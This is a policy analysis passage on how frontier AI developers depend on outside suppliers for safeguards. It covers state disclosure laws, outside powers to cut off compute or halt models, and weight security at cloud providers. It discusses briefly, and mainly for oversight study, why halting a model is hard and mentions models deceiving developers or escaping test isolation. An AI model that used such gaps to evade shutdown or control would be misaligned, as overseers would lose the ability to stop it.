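It makes sense for developers to disclose locations and guard schedules only to the regulator. It is harder to see why they should not tell the public that another company owns some of the protection and can withdraw it, since they could disclose this without naming the company or the building.

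### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the law specifies.

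A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, security for unreleased weights, and the response to serious incidents. Another is the use of third parties, but only to assess risks and test how well mitigations work. Like the governments at Seoul, the California Legislature apparently had evaluators in mind rather than the companies that guard the weights.

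A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far third-party evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law.

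A framework that describes real security practices in general terms would probably satisfy these duties, even if it didn't mention that another company runs some of the safeguards. METR's *Common Elements* found that developers' policies already followed a broadly similar pattern, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the EU Code and SB 53, so a developer could plausibly write one document for both. That document would have to follow the Code's stricter provisions on margins and conditions for failure, because SB 53 has no equivalent.

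### When silence becomes misleading

SB 53's ban on false statements does more to expose undisclosed reliance on safeguards run by others. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is implementing and complying with its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

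The ban covers statements, so complete silence about suppliers would probably not breach it. A statement that leaves out something important is another matter. Consider three things that a developer might write about a rented data centre:

| Statement | What the developer leaves out | Likely result under SB 53 (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|
| "Guards protect the site day and night." | The landlord employs them | Probably no breach, since the statement is true and the employer may not matter to the risk |
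| "Our security does not depend on any outside company." | The landlord controls every door | Probably a breach, unless the developer honestly and reasonably believed it |
| "We expect these protections to stay in place all year." | The landlord has given notice and there is no replacement | Probably a breach, since the developer knows why the forecast is doubtful |

The exception would matter most when a supplier deceived the developer. If the developer had inspected the site, obtained written assurances and repeated them in public, its mistake would look reasonable. If it had never asked the supplier about the safeguards, it might still have acted in good faith, but it would have more trouble showing that its statement was reasonable. The exception therefore gives developers a modest incentive to check the safeguards they describe, though they could also avoid having to defend their statements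 by disclosing less.

An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly shows that legislators added the exception by amendment. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from a large developer. One maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and a negligible share for the biggest developers, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may deter them more than the fine.

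A developer can also be penalised for failing to comply with its own framework. If it promised round-the-clock guards and the supplier withdrew them, the developer would appear to be in breach even though another company caused the failure. Holding developers answerable for the outside safeguards they promise seems right for the public, but it also gives them a reason to make only vague promises, such as to "work with partners" on security.

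### What a developer may redact

SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 does not list a contract with a supplier as a ground for redaction, though Anthropic's policy treats contractual obligations to third parties as a possible ground for redacting a risk report. A confidentiality clause alone would not seem to be enough to justify redacting a document that SB 53 requires. The developer could still argue that the arrangement was its own trade secret, or that publishing it would help thieves. Often it wouldn't need either argument, because the law wouldn't require it to mention the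 supplier.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If an agency supplied a safeguard under a contract that required secrecy, the contract might override the law's disclosure requirements. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A guard who works for the developer's landlord and notices an unguarded door would probably not be covered, although other whistleblower laws might help.

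### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it much closer to SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

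The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill, copies most of California's framework duties, the ban on misleading statements, the good-faith exception and the grounds for redaction. But New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten matters, whereas California asks only how it "approaches" them. This difference may matter because a developer that leaves all its physical security to a landlord would find it harder to describe that security in detail without mentioning the landlord. A New York court could plausibly find a framework inadequate that would pass in California, but that is a guess about how judges would read the wording.

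The bill also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or organisation was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or serious incident. So a developer could blame a careless contractor for a disaster even if it had not named the contractor beforehand. SB 53 has no matching provision.

Developers will have to file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The bill requires the statement to identify the developer, its main owners (if it is privately held) and its contact people, but not its suppliers. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements where they would make models safer or developers more open. New York could perhaps improve disclosure fastest, because the office could in principle ask developers which safeguards depend on outsiders without waiting for a new law.

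### The Illinois audit

Illinois goes further by requiring outsiders to check compliance. Its governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

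Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the law's section on frameworks. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from tying payment to the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

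The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority they need. The engrossed bill refers here to implementation by the developer, its employees and its contractors. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act does not define internal controls, and it interprets "implementation" as implementation of the framework.

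On a broad reading, an auditor would examine how the developer supervises a contractor that isolates hacking tests, and might well ask for the contract. On a narrow reading, the auditor would only check that the required executive had signed the required form. Neither reading clearly gives the auditor a right to enter a landlord's data centre. The bill gives auditors access to materials, but some of the most useful, such as the landlord's incident logs, may never reach the developer. Proposals for how auditors should work could partly fill that gap.

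Even the incident rules would not require a developer to report the loss of an outside safeguard, such as a landlord withdrawing its security guards, if nothing was stolen as a result. All three states define a critical safety incident as harm that has already occurred, except when a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

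| Rule | When it applies | Who sees the fullest version | Does hiding a third-party safeguard breach it? (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Rules for new models since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | AI Office | Probably, if losing it would foreseeably defeat the case for safety |
| SB 53, California | Since 1 January 2026 | The developer, which must keep the unredacted text | Only if the omission makes a statement materially misleading, or leaves the framework inadequate |
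| RAISE Act, New York | From 1 January 2027 | The developer, which must keep the unredacted text | As in California, with a somewhat stronger argument that the framework lacks detail |
| SB 315, Illinois | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Independent auditor | As in California, but an auditor may notice |

### Laws for customers and investors

Developers also have to obey older laws against misleading people, regardless of how many operations they used to train a model. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) applies the ban to a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct. State consumer laws and EU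 law contain similar bans.

If a developer selling a service to hospitals advertises that it alone controls access to their data, but a cloud company's staff can also get in, the claim is deceptive whether or not anyone is harmed. But the test for deception protects customers in their dealings with a company. Someone harmed by a stolen model may never have bought anything from its developer, and few customers consider who guards a chatbot's weights when choosing one. It could therefore be hard to show that a hidden safeguard mattered to a purchase, even if it was very important to public safety.

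Securities filings can reveal more about contracts. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K, it must discuss the material factors that make the investment risky and file certain important contracts, including ordinary supply contracts on which its business substantially depends. A large lease of computing hardware could easily qualify. The company can usually black out terms that are immaterial to investors and that it treats as confidential. A supplier's filing can also help. For instance, SpaceX's share-offering document may be a better source for the terms of its hardware lease than anything its tenant publishes.

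In a securities filing, information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Filings can therefore leave out facts that matter for safety. A landlord's right to cancel a lease would interest investors because the developer could lose revenue, and the filing might describe that loss at length without mentioning what would happen to the model weights. A small firm that isolates dangerous tests might cost too little for investors to care about, even though its failure could let a model escape onto the internet. Under SB 53, by contrast, a fall in the value of shares doesn't count toward the property damage used to measure a catastrophe.

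Securities law imposes no general duty to disclose everything important. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), a central anti-fraud provision, though a half-truth can. Separate rules penalise leaving required facts out of a registration statement, but a developer that doesn't sell shares to the public has no registration statement to file.

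### The White House accord

The newest American commitment is voluntary. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord also covers a board committee and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

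The accord is "morally binding", as Trump put it, but it is not a statute and creates no legally enforceable obligation, so no regulator or court can penalise a company merely for ignoring it. An overseer could complain in public or ask questions, but would need some other law to compel an answer. It is unclear from the reported terms whether an auditor would look at suppliers' safeguards or only at the developer's own.

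A company's public claims about the accord could still have legal consequences. If a large developer falsely announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic risk, California's attorney general could probably sue under SB 53. The violation would be the false announcement, so a company that skipped the audit and said nothing would have broken only the accord.

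## Can an outside power to cut off compute or halt a model serve as a safeguard?

An outside party can protect the public by stopping a model only if it notices the danger, has the power to act, and acts in time. Elon Musk claims the power to cut off the chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, but on the public evidence this would probably do little in an emergency. The US government had more effect in June 2026, when Anthropic took two models offline worldwide, reportedly because of a government order. The shutdown also cut off many people the order was not aimed at.

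### The lease and the post

Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* made the lease public on 6 May 2026. Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and gain more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms that day.

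Musk claimed on X the right to take the hardware back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention this right, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that it is unclear whether the contract includes it.

SpaceX disclosed some terms two weeks later in its S-1, the registration statement for its share offering. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, with lower fees in May and June 2026. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

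The passage contains no condition about harm, but the contract could still include one. SpaceX was summarising its contracts and left out at least one other important term, the minimum length of its biggest computing deal. On 28 May, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side after that, as NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026) reports. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* points out that the prospectus disclosed the notice period but not the 180 days.

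The companies have since enlarged the deal. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic's S-1, which puts the new total at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expects full delivery in December 2026. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January 2027 for one part of the deal and March 2027 for the other. After that, either side can leave on 90 days' written notice. The contracts could therefore end in late April and late June 2027 at the earliest, according to Infobae's calculation in *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

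A harm clause would matter more to Anthropic's investors than to SpaceX's, since Anthropic would lose its hardware without warning, so Anthropic's prospectus is a better place to look for one. Infobae and IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describe the exit terms in that prospectus as the fixed periods and the 90-day notice, with no separate exit for harm. This makes a written clause somewhat less likely, but only the contracts could rule it out.

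Anthropic does not appear to have commented on Musk's claim. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* reports that when journalists asked about the deal in May, the company referred them to a post by its co-founder Tom Brown and added nothing. In the post, which HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reproduces, Brown announced the expansion to Colossus 2 and thanked Musk's team, but didn't mention a right to cut off Anthropic's compute.

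### Who would decide, and on what evidence?

Musk did not define harm to humanity. Willison (2026) presumes in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk himself would decide what counts. Few people at SpaceX could overrule him. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale and could control the election of the whole board.

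His opinion of Anthropic has also changed quickly. In February, according to IBTimes UK, he accused its AI of hating white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil". By May he had met Anthropic's senior staff and was impressed. Given his February complaint, he might consider a chatbot's alleged political bias a harm to humanity. He could then use the right over bias, which no safety framework treats as a severe risk, and fail to use it over a risk that every framework treats as severe.

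Musk wrote that before signing, he asked what Anthropic does to make its model Claude good for humanity, and was then "ok leasing" the data centre. He has not published the standard he applied or said whether he will check again.

The owner of a data centre would also struggle to notice the harm. It can measure the power its machines draw, the traffic on its network, and how busy the chips are, but it can't normally read what a model writes to its users. A hospital or bank that used the model would object if it could. According to The Deep Dive, Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX capacity mainly for inference, which means running finished models for subscribers. Power readings would look much the same whether a subscriber was asking about making a pathogen or about a tax return.

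Some dangers would be easier to see from the outside, such as a huge, unexplained outbound transfer of data that might be model weights. But SpaceX would probably learn of most misuse from Anthropic, a government or the news, after at least some of the harm had happened.

### How fast could SpaceX act?

SpaceX could presumably switch the machines off within minutes, but the only way it has documented to end the contracts takes months. If Claude caused a disaster on 1 December 2026, SpaceX could not end even the first contract under those terms until late April 2027, almost five months later. An immediate right to reclaim the hardware would remove this delay, but the only evidence for such a right is still a single post.

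Musk's later remarks make an abrupt stop seem less likely. In his 28 May post, he promised that SpaceX would not leave Anthropic "hanging" and would provide "a reasonable off-ramp". A gradual exit is considerate to a customer, but it would not help when a model is doing serious damage.

Anthropic wants hardware that nobody can take away at short notice, but an emergency stop depends on someone being able to do so. So far the contracts have moved in Anthropic's favour. According to IBTimes UK, the original terms were three fixed months followed by 90 days' notice, which would have allowed an exit in about November 2026. The enlarged deal moved the earliest exit to April 2027. Customers and investors have good reason to welcome the change, but it weakened whatever safeguard the cancellation right provided.

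### Claude runs on other suppliers' chips too

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's hardware. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's figures for Anthropic's commitments to other suppliers, and Infobae reports some of the exit terms.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to spend | Can the supplier leave early? |
|---|---|---|
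| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after the fixed periods |
| Google | $111 billion | Mostly no, except over a serious breach that goes uncorrected |
| Amazon | $110 billion | As for Google |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | As for Google |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion, through 2033 and 2034 | Unclear |

SpaceX accounts for about a quarter of the total in the table. The figures are spending commitments over different periods, so they are only a rough guide to where Claude runs. If SpaceX reclaimed all its chips, Anthropic could serve fewer people, but Claude would be just as capable on the remaining hardware.

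Halting Claude completely without Anthropic's help would require every supplier that runs it to cut it off. If each of n suppliers would do so in time with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a complete stop is pⁿ. For example, with four suppliers and a probability of 1/2 for each (both numbers are invented), the chance is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. The suppliers would not really be independent, though, because an obvious catastrophe would alarm all of them at once and a subtle one might alarm none.

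An outside power to halt a model matters most when the developer refuses to halt it or has lost control of it, because otherwise the developer can turn it off itself. But a developer that refused could also move its work to another supplier. Anthropic very probably has plans for losing SpaceX as a supplier; Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that the company would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months. The better those plans protect Anthropic's business, the less SpaceX could do to stop Claude.

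A supplier also can't reach weights that a thief has already copied, but the thief would still need somewhere to run them. Solicitors Journal (2026) notes that frontier models usually require hardware on the scale of a data centre, so a thief would need the resources of a large corporation or a state. Cloud companies that checked their customers might stop a criminal gang from running the weights, but a state with its own data centres wouldn't need a cloud company.

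### What sudden withdrawal would do to safety work

Anthropic needs chips to run its classifiers, its planned AI searches of development logs and its tests of new models. If a supplier suddenly withdrew, this work would compete with paying customers for the remaining hardware.

Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its other infrastructure might not make up for the loss of a large facility. The company was already short of capacity before the SpaceX deal, and users ran into usage limits. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said revenue and usage were growing 80-fold a year in early 2026, when the company had planned for 10-fold growth.

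Limiting customers is probably the safest way to handle a compute shortage, because there is less use to monitor and the monitoring can stay the same. But a company that had just lost much of its capacity would also be losing sales, and might be tempted to cut back on testing or log searches instead. There is no evidence that Anthropic would do this, but a shutdown in Memphis could in principle raise the risk from every copy of Claude still running elsewhere. Anyone who counts the shutdown as a safeguard would have to subtract that added risk from its benefit.

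### A right in the hands of a competitor

Willison calls Musk's claimed right "a new form of supply chain risk for Anthropic". On this view, a prospectus should list it with other risks, such as earthquakes and chip shortages. SpaceX makes Grok, which competes with Claude, and has been training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents capacity. Musk has given a commercial reason for wanting the chips back, saying that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing power became very scarce.

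So far, outsiders have learned more about the deal's future from the chip market than from anything Claude has done. In May, SpaceX had more chips than it could use. A PitchBook analyst told Axios that Grok's user base had never grown enough to fill Colossus 1, so leasing it to Anthropic turned an idle asset into income just before the share sale. By the third quarter, Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, according to Bloomberg. A company in that position would be reluctant to cut off its customer, however worried it was about safety. SpaceX would become much more willing if demand for Grok surged or another customer offered to pay more.

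The November exchange about Anthropic's contract with SpaceX fits this pattern, because it was about who would want the chips next year. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, claiming that the contract would not last beyond mid-2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Infobae found no report of a cancellation notice.

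A useful safeguard should be more likely to operate as the danger grows, but SpaceX's incentive to withdraw its chips grows mainly with demand for them. The threat of losing the chips may make Anthropic more careful, but pleasing Musk is not the same as reducing catastrophic risk, and it might include keeping quiet about Grok's faults.

Musk is an extreme case of a wider problem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors as well as its suppliers. Anthropic has warned that the big cloud companies could favour their own AI products when allocating computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Stopping Claude would lose these companies money as investors but benefit them as competitors, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which interest had driven the decision.

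### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for customers worldwide, reportedly in response to a US government directive under export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. According to Solicitors Journal, the directive required Anthropic to limit both models to US nationals, even among its own staff, on national security grounds. Three days later, the nature of the security concern was still unclear.

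Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most advanced model and was unusually good at cybersecurity. Fable 5, launched days before the shutdown, was built on the same model but had extra restrictions against dangerous and illegal uses. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why the directive covered employees. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on the two models in late June, according to Newsbeast, so they lasted less than three weeks.

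The directive reached much further than a landlord could. The government did not have to find the servers or persuade four cloud companies, because Anthropic controlled access to the models wherever they ran. It was also fast compared with a 90-day notice. (The reports do not establish how many hours passed between the directive and the shutdown.)

The cutoff was also imprecise. The government reportedly wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too, possibly because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them apart. NDTV Profit reports that the company has since told investors that how it verifies customers varies by access channel. Anyone who used the models to find holes in their own software would have lost that help. If any of Anthropic's safety researchers were foreign nationals, the directive would have kept them from studying the models they were supposed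 to make safe.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Under the directive as reported, a British hospital would have lost access to the models, while an American criminal could have kept using them. The order appears to have restricted access without removing the weights, so a thief or a disloyal employee might still have reached them.

It is hard to judge whether the shutdown made anyone safer when the public doesn't know what the danger was. The shutdown came after months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration, during which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not allow its tools to be used in certain offensive operations. These reports don't show that the conflict caused the directive, but it is difficult for outsiders to rule that out when the government doesn't give its reasons.

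A developer could reasonably tell readers that governments have this power, but it would have a much weaker case for lowering its stated risk on that basis, since it can't know whether officials would notice the next danger or agree that it was one. The power also works only if the developer obeys and still controls its model. Solicitors Journal compares the directive with American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed once the software was freely available. An order to one company would likewise achieve little if an equally capable model were available to download.

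### Making suppliers into overseers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute suppliers could serve as an effective safeguard if the law gave them a defined role. It proposes four functions for them: securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records that let governments see large-scale computing, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against customers who break them.

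The researchers' case depends on how much a supplier can learn without reading a customer's data. They argue that the technical and billing information cloud companies already collect can reveal what type of work is under way, such as training or inference, and how much computing it has used. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy and constantly exchanging data for weeks, whereas demand for inference tends to rise and fall with users' habits.

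The amount of computing is roughly

C = N × F × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, F the operations each can perform per second, u the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and t the time in seconds. Take 220,000 chips, the approximate size of Colossus 1, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% of that speed. Together they perform about 9 × 10^19 operations per second and would reach 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 53, in roughly 13 days. The speed and efficiency are rough assumptions, but a supplier would know the real figures well enough to report that a customer might have crossed the line.

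This would be valuable against a company that secretly trained a very large model. It would help much less against misuse of a model already on sale, because a supplier can count operations without knowing what they are for. To find out, the supplier would have to inspect customers' work, and the researchers describe balancing confidentiality with reducing risk as a critical challenge. A developer could also split its work among several suppliers, each of which would see only part of the total unless they pooled their records.

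American policymakers have tried parts of the idea. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained very large models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train the biggest models, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It would have ensured that operators could stop a model, but an operator may still be reluctant to cut off a customer that provides a third of its revenue.

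One way to avoid that conflict is for the supplier to report unusual activity to a public authority. The authority would decide whether to order a stop and could send the order to every supplier and the developer at once. SpaceX wouldn't have to choose between its rental income and protecting the public, and Musk wouldn't decide what counts as harm. The authority would need technical staff who could act within hours, and courts or legislators would need to be able to review its decisions afterwards.

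An outside power to cut off compute would work only while developers rent their computing from someone else. Anthropic is starting to rely less on ordinary cloud services. Under its Anthropic Direct programme, it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings that others operate for it, according to IBTimes UK. The chips' owner and the building's operator might then each hold half of the power that a cloud supplier has today. Google trains its models in its own data centres. SpaceX trains Grok in Memphis on machines it owns, so no outside supplier could cut off the compute if Grok harmed humanity.

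## How much do secure weights and safe tests depend on suppliers?

Most of what suppliers do for safety is routine. Anthropic relies on cloud companies to protect machines that hold its model weights, on outside testers to keep hacking tests away from real targets, and on staffing vendors to vet people who help train its models. In 2026 it disclosed failures involving a tester and the vendors. In both cases, the outside party's protection was weak, but Anthropic had also switched off or neglected its own protections. In the dispute over the cloud companies, critics allege that Anthropic broke a commitment, but they do not allege a theft.

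### Model weights on rented machines

Customers can reach Anthropic's main models directly or through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, according to the inventory in the company's *Risk Report* (February 2026). A machine needs the weights to answer a customer, so the three cloud companies probably hold copies in many of their buildings. Although Anthropic decides which of its own employees may use the weights, each cloud company decides who enters its buildings and who supervises the people inside.

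In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic accepted responsibility for securing models in partners' environments. Models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction had to meet a standard called ASL-3 (for AI Safety Level). For security, this meant being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. If a model ran in a partner's environment, Anthropic had to document how it would meet the standard there too. That clause does not name the partners or describe what they had agreed to do.

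The same version, in force from 14 May 2025, narrowed the promise. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning any insider who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

Anthropic argued that protecting against these insiders would do little to reduce the risk from models at this level. It worried mainly that large numbers of users would get help from an unguarded model, and it considered a widely shared way around the filters a more likely cause of that than theft. It thought the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to the risk. This argument refers to employees, so it is unclear whether a technician or an executive at Amazon also counts as an insider.

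### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

Later in 2025, Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably falling short of the security commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He started from the principle that a developer's weights are no more secure than its compute providers.

Anthropic had promised to resist corporate espionage teams. Claude was available in so many cloud regions that its weights had to be in many ordinary data centres run by Amazon and Google, and Microsoft had just joined them. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited access to the machines. Habryka thought that a competent team would succeed, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its policy.

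He thought the arrangement did not match the commitments in the policy, but he did not consider it especially reckless. He thought there was about a 50% chance that one of the three companies had a capable team, and only about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

Anthropic's staff gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions, but said he could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton then added in a short message that the May change dealt with the concern. A second Anthropic employee wrote that the threat was out of scope, citing a US government definition of insider threats, and doubted that cloud companies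 have teams for stealing from their partners. If both answers are right, Anthropic protects weights in the cloud to the same standard as everywhere else, but that standard doesn't cover some of the people who run the cloud.

Habryka estimated that this reading would leave 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the promised protection, when he had expected 50 to 100. The employee replied that partners did not have thousands of people with authorised access to the weights. Later, the employee said that Anthropic does protect against attacks by partner staff who could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. That is a much stronger promise than the first answer implied, although the employee offered it as a personal impression.

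Participants also disagreed about the technology. One pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data. Habryka relied on Anthropic's own paper on what it would take to protect a model from the hardware's owner. He wrote that most of those measures were not yet standard practice in data centres.

The policy's wording supports Habryka's position, because its footnote on insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", which few readers would take to include an Amazon executive. But Anthropic's position better fits the purpose of the standard, since an executive who stole Claude for commercial gain would be unlikely to share it with terrorists. The employee conceded that such a theft could matter more once models are more capable, and promised to push for clearer wording in the next policy.

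### Weight security in the two risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic kept the exclusion and again defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. Its appendix on weight security does not specify whether a supplier's staff can be insiders, so the question Habryka raised was still open.

Anthropic had changed its explanation for leaving out the strongest attackers, though. In 2025, it reasoned that its models would add little to what these attackers could already do, and that theft by insiders barely affected the risk. In February, it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new methods would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both explanations may be true, but readers learn only from the later one that Anthropic could not close the gap if it needed to.

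The appendix lists ten notable security controls, most of which govern Anthropic's staff, devices and accounts. For example, a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make a large theft slower and easier to spot. Another control uses the cloud companies' own tools to stop anyone storing weights outside approved places. Anthropic considered physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure as threats, but none of the ten controls is a guard, a lock or a camera at a data centre. The data centres' owners may well provide all of these, in which case the list covers only Anthropic's share of the security work.

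Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, summarises the new appendix on weights. The excluded attackers were much the same as before. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop them. It expected the work to get harder, partly because models were improving faster than defences and partly because thieves would have more to gain as Anthropic closed off other ways of exploiting its models. Another problem it named was that it was adding computing capacity at suppliers whose security was unevenly developed.

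Unevenness matters because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose three suppliers each have a 0.1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and a fourth has a 2% chance (the figures are invented). If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one supplier loses them is

1 − 0.999³ × 0.98 ≈ 2.3%.

Almost all of the risk comes from the fourth supplier, and making the other three perfect would only reduce the total to 2%. Anthropic's admission that its providers are uneven is therefore more informative than most of the controls it lists. To use this information, a reader would also need to know roughly how weak the weakest provider is and whether it holds the most dangerous models.

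The public version of the August report gives less detail on the controls than the February one. In February, for public safety, Anthropic redacted part of its description of one control, the rule on second approvals, and all of a neighbouring appendix. In August it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A caveat might be, for instance, that a control does not yet work at a new supplier's site. The secrecy is defensible, but it means outsiders cannot tell how much of the list applies at each site. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the report but, as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had not done so.

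A developer can reduce its dependence on a supplier while still renting the supplier's machines. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of 31 August, describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April, when new infrastructure was arriving quickly. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic can apply these safeguards itself on rented machines, but they do less against somebody who controls the machines.

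### Tests that reached real organisations

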